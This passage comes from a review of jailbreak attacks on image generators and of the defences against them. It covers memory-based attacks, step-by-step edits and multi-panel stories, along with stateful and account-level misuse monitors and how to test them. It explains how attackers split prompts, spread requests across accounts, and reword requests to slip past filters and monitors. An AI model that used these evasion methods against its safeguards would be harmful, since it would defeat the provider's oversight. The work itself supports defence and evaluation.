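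Two other defences were less successful. The caption check describes the finished picture and runs a text filter on the description. Adding it to the ordinary image filter helped a little, but using it instead of that filter raised Inception's success rate to 36.0% on the 30 prompts. Zhao and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the combined pieces, which read less smoothly than an ordinary sentence. But ordinary users also build up pictures in fragments, so at one threshold the test flagged harmless conversations at least as often as harmful ones, and at a higher threshold it missed more than 80% of the harmful ones.

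### How much of the success depends on memory

Inception differs from SneakyPrompt and DACA in much more than its use of memory. It also splits prompts by grammar, expands blocked pieces with a language model and corrects itself after refusals. We can't tell from its 20-point lead over SneakyPrompt which of these differences matters.

One test by Zhao and colleagues comes closer. When the language model rewrote each prompt as a whole instead of splitting it, the success rate fell from 28.7% to 16.7%, so more than half of it remained without splitting. The other 12 percentage points show the value of splitting, which is still different from the value of memory, because an attacker could split a prompt, refine the pieces and then send them all together.

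The memory scanner gives some evidence about that option. With a full history, the service joins all the messages into one prompt and passes it to the generator. Every attack that succeeded despite the scanner must therefore have produced a joined text that OpenAI's moderation model accepted. An attacker could send the same text to a stateless service as a single request, and the same moderation model should accept it there too. With the scanner on, Inception kept 86% of its success rate on the larger set of prompts and 74% on the smaller, so by this reasoning most of its success in the simulation didn't need memory.

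This is an inference, because the published experiments don't include the joined prompts as first requests. The labels that mark separate turns might affect the moderation model or the generator, and the result might not hold for commercial services, where a chat model interprets the conversation. A tester could easily check by joining the pieces of each successful conversation and sending them to the same generator and filters with an empty history. If the success rate stayed close to the original, the memory would have served mainly as a convenient way to assemble the prompt.

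The comparison of memory types also gives mixed support to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that better memory makes a service easier to attack. Inception found successful conversations for 40% of the 30 prompts with a full history and 30% with a summary. But when they sent the conversations again, the summary had the higher success rate, at 25.7% compared with 21.3% for the full history. Retrieval was lowest on both sets of prompts in this second test.

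### When the picture carries the state

An attacker can also build a forbidden picture through edits. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) splits a request into a harmless first picture and one or more changes to it. If the dog service also banned posters with the word "dog", a user could ask for a poster that reads "hot dog" and then ask the service to remove "hot". To get a picture of a dog, the user might start with a wolf on a porch and ask for softer ears, a smaller body and a collar.

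Wang, Gao and colleagues turned 150 requests that four chat services had all refused into 1,070 sequences of edits. Only 19.3% of the test cases used pictures without text slogans. People judged that 62.3% of the sequences succeeded on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding something harmless and then removing it worked best on average, probably because the sensitive word never has to appear in an edit. Some attacks that failed in two steps succeeded with longer sequences.

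They also compared the method with five simple prompt tricks, such as role-play, on 50 requests. Step-by-step editing succeeded on 60% to 86% of them, and no trick exceeded 14%. However, step-by-step editing tried about seven sequences of edits per request and needed only one to work. A trick with a 14% chance of success would work at least once in seven independent tries about 65% of the time. Repeated tries of the same trick are unlikely to be independent, but the method's real advantage is still smaller than the gap between the reported success rates.

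In principle, this attack also works on a stateless editing interface like xAI's, because the picture the user resubmits carries the earlier steps. Wang, Gao and colleagues didn't test this. They worked by hand on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, which kept the picture and the conversation.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. In its multi-turn task, each edit starts from the previous picture and a new instruction. All the image-generating tasks use the same 781 forbidden scenes, so the results can be compared when a scene is requested in one prompt, through one edit of a supplied picture, or through several edits. Three models judged the pictures, and their scores agreed closely with human reviewers' scores.

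| System | Single prompt | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

Several edits produced more harmful pictures than a single prompt on the two commercial systems, but fewer on the eight open models that supported both tasks, including Qwen-Image and OmniGen2. This is probably because the open models have no filter to evade, so splitting a scene into steps only gives the content more chances to drift. On a filtered service, the benefit of splitting outweighs the drift, but only by 5 to 10 points. Most of Gemini's increase appears after one edit, which suggests that supplying a picture matters more than taking many turns.

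Services check submitted pictures much less strictly than they check text. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested editing systems on 5,940 pairs of pictures and instructions. Gemini refused 87.1% of requests with an unsafe instruction, and GPT refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe and the instruction neutral, Gemini refused only 24.2% and GPT 22.4%. The picture can also come from another company's service, in which case a provider that monitors only its own conversations has no record of how it was made. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) describes pictures that look ordinary when generated but carry hidden information that adds unwanted content, such as a brand, when someone edits them later.

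Wang, Gao and colleagues propose a defence called think-twice prompting, which asks the model to describe the picture it is about to make and decide whether it is safe. They tested it on 40 attacks that had worked on all four services. Asking only for a description stopped 26% of them on average, asking for a safety decision stopped 94%, and asking for both stopped 97%. They didn't report how many harmless requests the extra instruction would block.

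### Chat assistants in 2026

Newer image models can keep characters and settings consistent over a conversation, which creates a risk that Inception doesn't cover. If the dog service also banned stories about dogs, a user could ask for separate pictures of an empty basket, a chewed slipper and a lead missing from its hook. An output filter that checks one picture at a time would pass all three because none shows a dog, even though the series is clearly about one.

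*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 hateful stories, each told in two to five ordinary-looking pictures. It varied the language and drawing style across 4,950 conversations with five image models from Google and OpenAI. The models failed to complete between 2.2% and 6.2% of the stories. Human reviewers found the intended hateful meaning in 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed ones. The two lowest rates came from older models that garbled Chinese lettering. In English, every model reached at least 96.9%.

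These figures don't measure the effect of memory, because Leng and colleagues didn't request the pictures in separate sessions. Someone could request each picture separately from a stateless service and arrange the results afterwards. The characters would be less consistent, but a story that depends on a basket and a slipper would still make sense.

Checking the combined history worked much better here than against Inception. Before each new picture, a general-purpose language model checked all the prompts so far. It flagged 97.3% of the hateful stories and 1.82% of harmless stories written to resemble them. When the user supplied the first picture, it checked that too, and flagged 92.6% of the hateful stories and none of the harmless ones.

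The choice of checker probably explains part of the difference. The memory scanner used OpenAI's moderation model. When Leng and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation service the finished stories as single combined pictures, it detected only 7.3% of them. The hateful prompts were also easier to interpret together, because the story had to make sense to a reader. Nobody had rewritten them to get past the monitor, whereas Inception keeps changing its pieces until they pass. The 97.3% figure is therefore probably too optimistic against a determined attacker. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from two errors in 110 harmless stories.

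Providers now combine several of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first checks the request and a second model that examines the submitted pictures together with the prompt, then later inspects the result. Examining pictures and prompts together addresses the gap that Yang, Wu and colleagues measured. In tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such a picture reached the user in 1.09% of attempts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two 2.5 models, and in 1.64% with the 2.0 version. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports these results by subject, such as violence or self-harm, and gives no separate rate for requests spread over several turns.

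## Monitors that keep a record of past requests

The checks described so far cover one request or, at most, one conversation. An attacker who refines prompts against a stateless generator sends each request separately, so none of these checks covers the whole series. However, the provider's logs usually contain all of the requests.

One account at the dog-banning service might ask for a dog on a porch, a hound on a porch, a shepherd's helper on a porch and a loyal companion on a porch, all within ten minutes. The service blocks the first three requests and passes the fourth, which looks harmless alone but much less so after the others. Defences that use a record of past requests are called stateful detection.

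### How stateful detection works

Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed the method to protect image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). The attacker wants an adversarial example, a picture with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it. Without access to the classifier's weights, the attacker finds these changes by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and noting the labels.

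The detector keeps a history for each account. A neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each new picture $x$ into a list of 256 numbers, $E(x)$. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated pictures. The detector finds the 50 stored requests closest to the new one, $x_1, \ldots, x_{50}$, and raises an alarm if their average distance is below a threshold $\delta$:

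$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert < \delta$$

Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images would trigger an alarm if submitted as requests in random order. After an alarm, the provider can close the account and clear its history.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one caused 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. Both attacks sent about 51 queries per alarm, so the detector reacted almost as soon as it had 50 earlier requests to compare. Attackers who know about the detector can disguise their queries. The best disguise that Chen and colleagues tried reduced alarms to 97 and succeeded 76% of the time.

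Clearing the history after each alarm keeps comparisons fast, but it also lets a persistent attacker start again with no record. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the encoder with a faster method. It rounds off the pixel values, cuts the picture into short overlapping strips and turns each strip into a hash, a code that is very hard to convert back into pixels. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint and rejects any new picture that shares more than 25 hashes with a stored fingerprint. The stored fingerprints come from all users, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker.

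Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It detected four of the five attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the other after 19 to 48. When the system rejected every query Blacklight flagged, no attacker succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the detector from 2019, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes adaptive attacks that defeated both of these detectors and two others. Researchers are still developing stateful detection for classifiers, as in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

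### From similar pictures to similar prompts

Neither detector would work unchanged on a text-to-image service, partly because attacks there can take so few queries. JailFuzzer needed about 7 queries per prompt with moderate memory, and MIND needed about 14 on SDXL. A detector that requires 50 similar requests would miss both, although it might catch TCBS, which needed 532. Blacklight is better at detecting short attacks, but when Li and colleagues reduced their recorded attacks to ten queries each, its detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

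The other obstacle is that prompts can vary much more than adversarial examples. An adversarial example has to stay close to the original picture, because a large change would defeat its purpose, but an attacker can change every word of a jailbreak prompt as long as the generated picture keeps its content. Fingerprints made from short runs of words, which plagiarism detectors use, would probably catch SneakyPrompt, since it replaces only a few words, but they would miss a complete rewrite. To connect "a dog asleep on a porch" with "the old guardian dreaming of rabbits", a monitor would need an encoder that compares meanings, and even that might fail.

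Unlike a classifier, an image service has a record of which requests its filters blocked, and a run of refusals on one subject is more suspicious than a run of similar requests. The provider also has the pictures, including those the output filter withheld. An attacker who wants a particular scene will tend to get similar pictures even from very different prompts, so comparing pictures might work better than comparing text.

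That remains a conjecture, because no published study appears to have tested account-level stateful detection on a text-to-image service. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues tried a memory scanner against Inception. The scanner checks the combined history of a single session.

### Monitors for language models

There has been more work on text. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones, ask a well-guarded model each one separately, and combine the answers with a weaker model. The test set was 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. With GPT-5 as the guarded model, splitting obtained correct answers to 50.6% of the questions, compared with 13.3% for PAIR.

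The split questions were also harder to detect one at a time. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split questions. Training on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

They then judged users instead of single prompts. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and gives them to a language model to judge together. If it checked only the most recent requests, an attacker could push the harmful ones out of view by adding harmless ones. For split questions, this monitor raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. Adding many harmless requests still greatly increased false alarms.

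A record of one account's requests can't reveal an attack spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore group requests from all accounts by similarity. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. If a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious of them together. This step is slow, but about 99% of traffic doesn't require it.

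The tests used coding agents that carried out pieces of a cyberattack. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor without the shared record caught 55%. The grouped monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the system. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups, so the researchers compared each request with a set of related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. This second result is more relevant to image services, since iterative refinement produces many such variants.

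### Ordinary users refine prompts too

People rarely get the picture they want on the first attempt. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, examined public logs from 2022 and grouped prompts into sessions with no gap longer than 30 minutes between prompts. Sessions averaged about 10 prompts on Midjourney and 14 on Stable Diffusion, with medians of 4 and 5. Users typically changed three to five terms from one prompt to the next. The most frequent prompt in the Stable Diffusion log appeared 1,010 times, always from the same user.

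Swapping "dog" for "cat" was among the most common one-word changes. At the dog-banning service, that could simply be someone accepting the rule.

Sessions can cover several subjects, so they overstate how long people work on one picture. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) uses word overlap to group Midjourney prompts into attempts at a single scene. The average group had 1.58 prompts, and 645 of 107,051 groups, or 0.6%, had ten or more. A monitor that flagged groups of ten or more prompts would leave nearly all groups unflagged. But the 645 groups could belong to as many as 2% of the 30,394 users, and the data covered less than six weeks in one channel.

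Even a small percentage matters because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million active accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor looks for clusters of similar requests and flags 90% of attackers and 1% of ordinary users. Write $\pi$ for the share of attackers, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers is

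$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than one flagged account in a hundred belongs to an attacker. Suppose the monitor also requires that filters blocked at least half of the similar requests, and that 80% of the flagged attackers and 2% of the flagged ordinary users meet this requirement.

| | Attackers | Ordinary users | Attackers' share |
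|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Many similar requests | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| At least half of them blocked | 72 | 200 | 26% |

The refusals make the flag far more useful, but nearly three in four flagged accounts still belong to innocent users. Some of these users may have had harmless requests refused. If a crude blocklist refuses a request for a picture of a hot dog, the user will probably reword it several times, much as an attacker would.

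Published false-alarm rates are high by this standard. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which compares monitors on synthetic data, allows them to flag up to 10% of harmless cases. In the example, that would be up to 99,990 ordinary users. A false-alarm rate per request also understates the rate per user. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and its errors are independent, a user who sends 62 requests, the median in the Stable Diffusion log, has a 6% chance of at least one false alarm.

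Adjusting the similarity threshold can't remove the problem, because detecting more attacks also means raising more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off. It therefore seems sensible to use similarity to decide which accounts need a closer look, and to require more evidence before suspending anyone. Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious requests instead of banning accounts partly because a mistake then does less harm to the user.

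### Retention, multiple accounts and offline preparation

This kind of monitor has to keep a record of what people asked for, which may be sensitive. Chen and colleagues store encodings instead of pictures, partly to reduce the privacy risk, and Blacklight's hashes reveal even less. A monitor that compares the meaning of prompts probably can't protect privacy as well, because the numbers it stores have to preserve that meaning.

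Deleting records sooner protects users but helps patient attackers. Li and colleagues calculated that if Blacklight cleared its records every day, an attacker who waited for the next reset after each rejection would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. Short retention would protect an image service much less, because a jailbreak that takes a dozen requests is far easier to spread out. *Magnet* (2026) argues for monitoring language models over longer periods, since a user can build up a harmful capability through separate sessions that each look innocent.

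Attackers can also divide their requests among accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reply that new accounts cost money and effort, especially if the provider checks identity or payment details, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. The provider can also compare requests across accounts, but ordinary users submit identical prompts too. In the Stable Diffusion log, 16,950 different prompts came from more than one user, and 69 users had typed just "cat". Conversely, a developer's app may send many customers' requests through one account. Without an identifier for each customer, their unrelated requests form a single history.

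A record of requests cannot reveal work that an attacker does offline, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This limit applies to the attackers trained in advance on open image models, so the filters alone must stop the finished prompt. A shared record could still help later if the prompt circulates, because near-identical requests will then arrive from many accounts.

### What image providers disclose

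OpenAI and Midjourney both say publicly that they act against accounts as well as single requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse users' content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. The company assesses flagged accounts or conversations and can withdraw access. Its policies also prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, so a user can break the rules without obtaining a prohibited image.

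OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card lists better "offline and online monitoring enforcement" among recent improvements, in addition to the checks on each request and picture. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, OpenAI says that it bans accounts that try to obtain child sexual exploitation material, and that its experts review content only after a classifier flags it.

Under Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, the service automatically blocks some text and images, and people who break its terms may receive a warning, a time-out or a ban. Midjourney prohibits automated use with rare exceptions, so most of the attack programs in this literature would break its rules whatever their prompts contained. The guidelines also limit each user to one account, so rotating between accounts is itself a violation. In the version that the policy archive ConductAtlas captured in September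 2026, anyone who attempts a violation in the image editor faces suspension or a ban without a refund.

Neither company appears to have published how often its monitoring catches repeated attempts at a prohibited image, or how many of the accounts it suspends belong to ordinary users.

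## How to test a generator that holds no conversation

An attack program that succeeds after 20 requests may have learned from its failures, or it may just have had 20 chances. Most published experiments don't separate these explanations, because they compare whole programs that differ in their prompts, their feedback and the number of requests they send. A tester can separate them by fixing the number of requests and varying only the information the attacker receives.

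### Five conditions with the same budget

For the dog-banning service, a tester might write requests for 200 different scenes with dogs and put each one through five conditions.

| Condition | What the attacker uses to write the next prompt | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing; the original goes out once | |
| Repetition | Nothing; the same text goes out 20 times | More chances |
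| Independent rewordings | The original request only | New wordings |
| Refinement without attacker memory | The original, the latest prompt and its result | Feedback |
| Refinement with attacker memory | The original and all earlier prompts, results and scores | Memory |

The direct request is also the first request in the repetition series, so it adds no requests. Each of the other four conditions gets 20 requests per scene. The same language model should write all the new prompts under the same instructions, with only the record it receives differing.

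Refinement without memory is easy to get wrong, because a language model's earlier attempts stay in its context as long as the same conversation continues. The tester has to start a new conversation for every prompt and include only the latest result.

The count should include blocked requests, and every picture if the service returns several at once. Attempts on a substitute model, such as those made during PromptTune's training, should go in a separate column.

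The judge that counts successes should not be the one whose scores guide the attacker, since an attack can come to exploit that judge's mistakes. The tester should also mix the conditions in random order, in case the operator changes the service during the test. The tester should arrange access in advance, because if account monitoring suspends the tester halfway through, the remaining prompts will be tested on a different system.

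### Why repetition is a necessary baseline

Suppose a direct request for a dog succeeds 5% of the time, because the output filter occasionally misses one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An attack program that reports a success rate of 64% after 20 requests may therefore have learned nothing at all.

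The formula can't replace the measurement, because the same 5% average can hide different distributions of risk across scenes. If every scene has a 5% chance on each attempt, 20 attempts raise the success rate to 64%. If 5% of the scenes always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5%. The same uncertainty affects published figures, such as the 1.09% failure rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. With 20 attempts per prompt, between 1.09% and about 20% of prompts could succeed, depending on how the risk is spread across them.

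Both patterns occur with harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools on interactive storytelling tasks, reports that models refused innocent creative prompts and that trying again sometimes worked. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, lists neutral prompts that Google's Nano Banana 2 refused on all three random seeds.

Repetition should help against output filters and language-model reviewers, whose verdicts can vary between attempts, but not against a conventional text classifier.

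All five conditions use the same scenes, so the tester can compare any two of them scene by scene. Suppose refinement with memory succeeds on 120 of the 200 scenes and refinement without memory on 104. If both succeed on 90 scenes, another 30 succeed only with memory and 14 only without it. McNemar's test, which OpenAI uses to compare its image models, is based only on those 44 scenes where the results differ. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

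A program like JailFuzzer uses what it learned from earlier scenes on later ones, so its results are not independent. The tester should run it several times with the scenes in different orders and check how much the success rate varies between runs.

### One program, two very different scores

JailFuzzer's reported success rate also depends heavily on the test. Dong and colleagues, who built it, report a 100% bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who built MIND, ran JailFuzzer against the same type of filter and measured an attack success rate of 12.63%.

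| | Dong and colleagues | Yang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer's result | 100% | 12.63% |
| Image model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Prompts | A set of 200 with not-safe-for-work content | 95 sexual prompts from I2P |
| What counts as success | The service returns a picture with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26 to the original prompt | NudeNet finds an exposed body part in the picture |
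| Most requests per prompt | 54 | Not given in the main text |

Chance can't explain the gap. The lower figure is 12 successes out of 95, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 21%.

The definition of success probably explains a lot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues count a picture as a success only if it gets past the filter and NudeNet still detects nudity in it. For Dong and colleagues, a picture that keeps the people, room and lighting but loses the nudity may be similar enough to count.

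The prompts matter too, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues used only sexual prompts in this test, and sexual content is the only subject the filter was built to detect. Any violent prompts among the 200 that Dong and colleagues used would have passed the filter more easily. The change from version 1.4 to 1.5 of the image model probably matters least.

All the earlier attacks seem to have done poorly under these conditions. In the same test, SneakyPrompt scored 20%, DACA 5.26% and the metaphor method 12.63%. All three scored far higher against the same type of filter in the studies described earlier, so JailFuzzer's low score is not unusual for this test.

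A baseline of direct requests, sent without any attack, would have helped to interpret JailFuzzer's 12 successes. Hsu and colleagues used similar prompts with the filter on and no attack, and found nudity in 7.4% of the pictures. If the same rate applied here, seven of the 12 successes would have needed no attack.

Some of the gap remains unexplained. Dong and colleagues also attacked SafeGen, an image model altered to avoid sexual content. In that test, their program could stop only when a combination of NudeNet and Q16 found forbidden content. This is much closer to the definition that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used, yet the results were 82% and 9.47%. Q16 detects other kinds of harmful content as well as nudity, so it may have accepted more pictures, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 points.

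JailFuzzer evidently produced a different kind of prompt in each study. Its prompts had an average GPT-2 perplexity of between 28 and 39 in the tests by Dong and colleagues, but 488 in those by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. The two groups' figures for DACA roughly agree, at 38 to 80 and 49 respectively.

One possible reason is that the I2P prompts were odd to begin with. JailFuzzer makes limited changes to a prompt, so it might keep a strange list of keywords that DACA would rewrite completely. A few extreme prompts could also have raised the average, or the second group may have run the program with different models or a smaller budget. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

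JailFuzzer's code is public, so another group could settle much of this by running it on both sets of prompts and scoring every picture under both definitions. If the score changed mainly with the definition, the two results would be compatible. If JailFuzzer still scored far above 12.63% on the sexual prompts with NudeNet as the judge, the most likely cause would be a difference in how the two groups ran it.

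### What to report besides the success rate

A prompt may succeed by chance on one random seed, so the tester should run it again on new ones. Dong and colleagues did this for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Prompts that had passed a text filter always passed again, as with SneakyPrompt. Against filters that examine the picture, only 50% to 69% passed again, depending on the filter and the models involved. On DALL·E 3, about 68% to 70% worked again.

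One repeat per prompt is not enough to interpret a success rate. A rate of 50% could mean that half the prompts always work, or that every prompt works half the time. Ten repeats per prompt would distinguish the two cases. In the first, each prompt would succeed ten times or never, while in the second, about 98% of prompts would succeed between two and eight times.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, an attacker who produces 20 harmless pictures has an 18% chance of at least one false success. A person should therefore check every picture that decides a result.

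Reviewers should check some of the unflagged pictures too. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 pictures, and reviewers find nothing forbidden in a random sample of 300 from the rest. The judge could still have missed forbidden content in as much as 1% of the unflagged pictures, which would mean 97 more successes. A sample weighted towards pictures that the judge nearly flagged would find misses more efficiently, but the analysis would have to correct for the weighting.

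A service that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a test also needs harmless requests. For the dog service, these could include a hot dog stand, a dogwood tree and a wolf. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Not all of the refused prompts were harmless, so these aren't false-alarm rates. Refusals also affect other measurements. *IMPLICIT-Bench* notes that its bias score for Nano Banana 2 is based on a different mix of prompts, because the refused ones produced no pictures to score.

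The results should also show which layer stopped each attempt. An outsider usually sees only the first layer that blocks a request, but a provider can let the request continue internally and record what every layer would have done. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives such a breakdown. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images generated from adversarial prompts violated OpenAI's rules. The prompt filter would have caught 77.2% of these and the image filter 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, leaving 27 that neither detected.

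If the two filters made independent mistakes, we would expect only about 20 pictures to escape both. The excess is small, but it suggests that some requests are hard for both filters. Unlike a total success rate, the breakdown also shows that the prompt filter caught 60 violating pictures that the image filter missed.

The whole design is affordable. Testing 200 scenes under four conditions, with up to 20 requests each, would take at most 16,000 requests, or $400 at the 2.5 cents per image quoted in the first section. Repeating 300 successful prompts ten times each would add $75. The attacking models and the human reviewers would cost extra, and the reviewers would probably cost the most.

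### The plain interface and the chat product

The plain interface and the chat product need separate tests, even when they share an image model. The chat product's language model can make an attack harder, while its session memory can make one easier. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which one affected the result.

Three setups would separate the effects of the image generator, the chat product around it, and the conversation history. The tester first sends prompts through the plain interface, then sends the same prompts to the chat product with a new conversation for each, and finally lets the attacker continue a conversation over several turns. Any difference between the first two setups comes from the rest of the product, mainly the language model. To find out whether a long conversation adds anything, the tester should compare it with as many fresh conversations as it has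 turns. Some chat products remember details across conversations, so the tester has to turn that feature off.

The Images 2.0 card gives an idea of how much the layer around an image model can affect the output. In thinking mode, a reasoning model trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones works on the request before the image model draws it. Only 6.7% of the images in this mode violated the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the filters caught a smaller share of those violations, 87.5% instead of 96.1%. As a result, the violating images that would have escaped the filters made up almost the same share of all images, 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in the standard mode.

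The two modes could therefore respond very differently to an attacker who adapts. In thinking mode, more of the protection comes from the step that makes the request safe. If an attacker found wordings that survived this step, the later filters might stop fewer of the resulting pictures than they do in standard mode. A fixed list of prompts can't show whether such wordings are easy to find.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

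OpenAI's system cards for image models combine good practice with some large gaps. For image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) reports that it let outside testers develop and use jailbreaks. It then turned thousands of their adversarial conversations into automated tests and tracked both unsafe images and unnecessary refusals.

An automated replay can't adapt to the system's responses as the original testers could. If a new version refuses the third message, the replay still sends the recorded fourth message, which was written in reply to the old version's answer. A replay therefore shows whether known attacks still work, but it probably underestimates what the same testers could achieve against the new version.

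The card for Images 2.0, published in April 2026, breaks down the results by filter and uses the consensus of ten judgements by an automatic grader for each picture. OpenAI ran the same prompts again in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters well. It pooled the results, so the card doesn't show how often repeating a prompt turned a failure into a success.

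The September card for Images 2.5 compares new and old models on the same prompts and gives results by subject, which differ widely. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, while 87.7% of hateful prompts led to a safe picture. The highest rate of unsafe pictures shown to the user was 2.86%, for prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. The card gives no separate rate for jailbreak attempts, which it groups with religious figures and several other subjects under "other". OpenAI acknowledges that automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a "fixed adversarial test set".

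Of these three cards, only the one from 2025 describes tests based on adversarial conversations. Neither of the 2026 cards reports results for an attacker who adapts to the system or for attacks spread over several turns. Neither reports how often the system refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists another card, for Images 2.6.

A fixed set of prompts suits comparisons between versions, because a change in the results can't come from a change in the prompts. It is much less informative about determined users, who reword a request after a refusal. Providers could keep the fixed set and also test a smaller sample under the five conditions, with the same budget for each new model. The repetition condition alone would show whether a 1% failure rate comes from a few prompts on which the model often fails or from a small risk on every prompt.

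### What public benchmarks can supply

Public benchmarks mostly have the same limitation, though they are useful sources of starting requests. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) contains 6,432 prompts in six main categories and 14 subcategories. Each prompt comes with a written reason why it is risky, and the benchmark's image detector uses these reasons to decide whether a picture shows the harm described. This detector is better suited to measuring attack success than a general nudity detector, which can't recognise a fraudulent document or a hateful symbol.

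*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests attack and defence methods as well as counting how many listed prompts succeed, but using the list alone measures only the direct-request condition. To cover the full design, a tester would sample prompts from each category and generate the repetitions, rewordings and refinements separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they used 100 prompts about weapons and conflict from the collection as starting points for MIND.

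The way a benchmark selects its prompts affects the results. According to *InGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence and reviews earlier benchmarks, Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated pictures are unsafe. A prompt that produces an unsafe picture half the time would pass this test only about 19% of the time. The rule gives clear results on an unprotected model, but it excludes many of the prompts for which repeated attempts matter most.

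Most of the benchmarks that *InGuard* reviews release only risky prompts, so they can't measure unnecessary refusals. Six-CD also includes harmless prompts, made by deleting the forbidden concept from a risky prompt or taken from ordinary image captions. For the dog service, these would be prompts for an empty porch or a bowl of fruit, which aren't close enough to the rule to show whether the service wrongly refuses a wolf or a hot dog.

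Public prompts also become less useful over time. A developer can train a filter on them, deliberately or because they appear in the training data. The model may then do well on those prompts without becoming safer against new wordings. A tester should write some new requests for each round and keep them private.

### Harmless stand-ins, reviewers and disclosure

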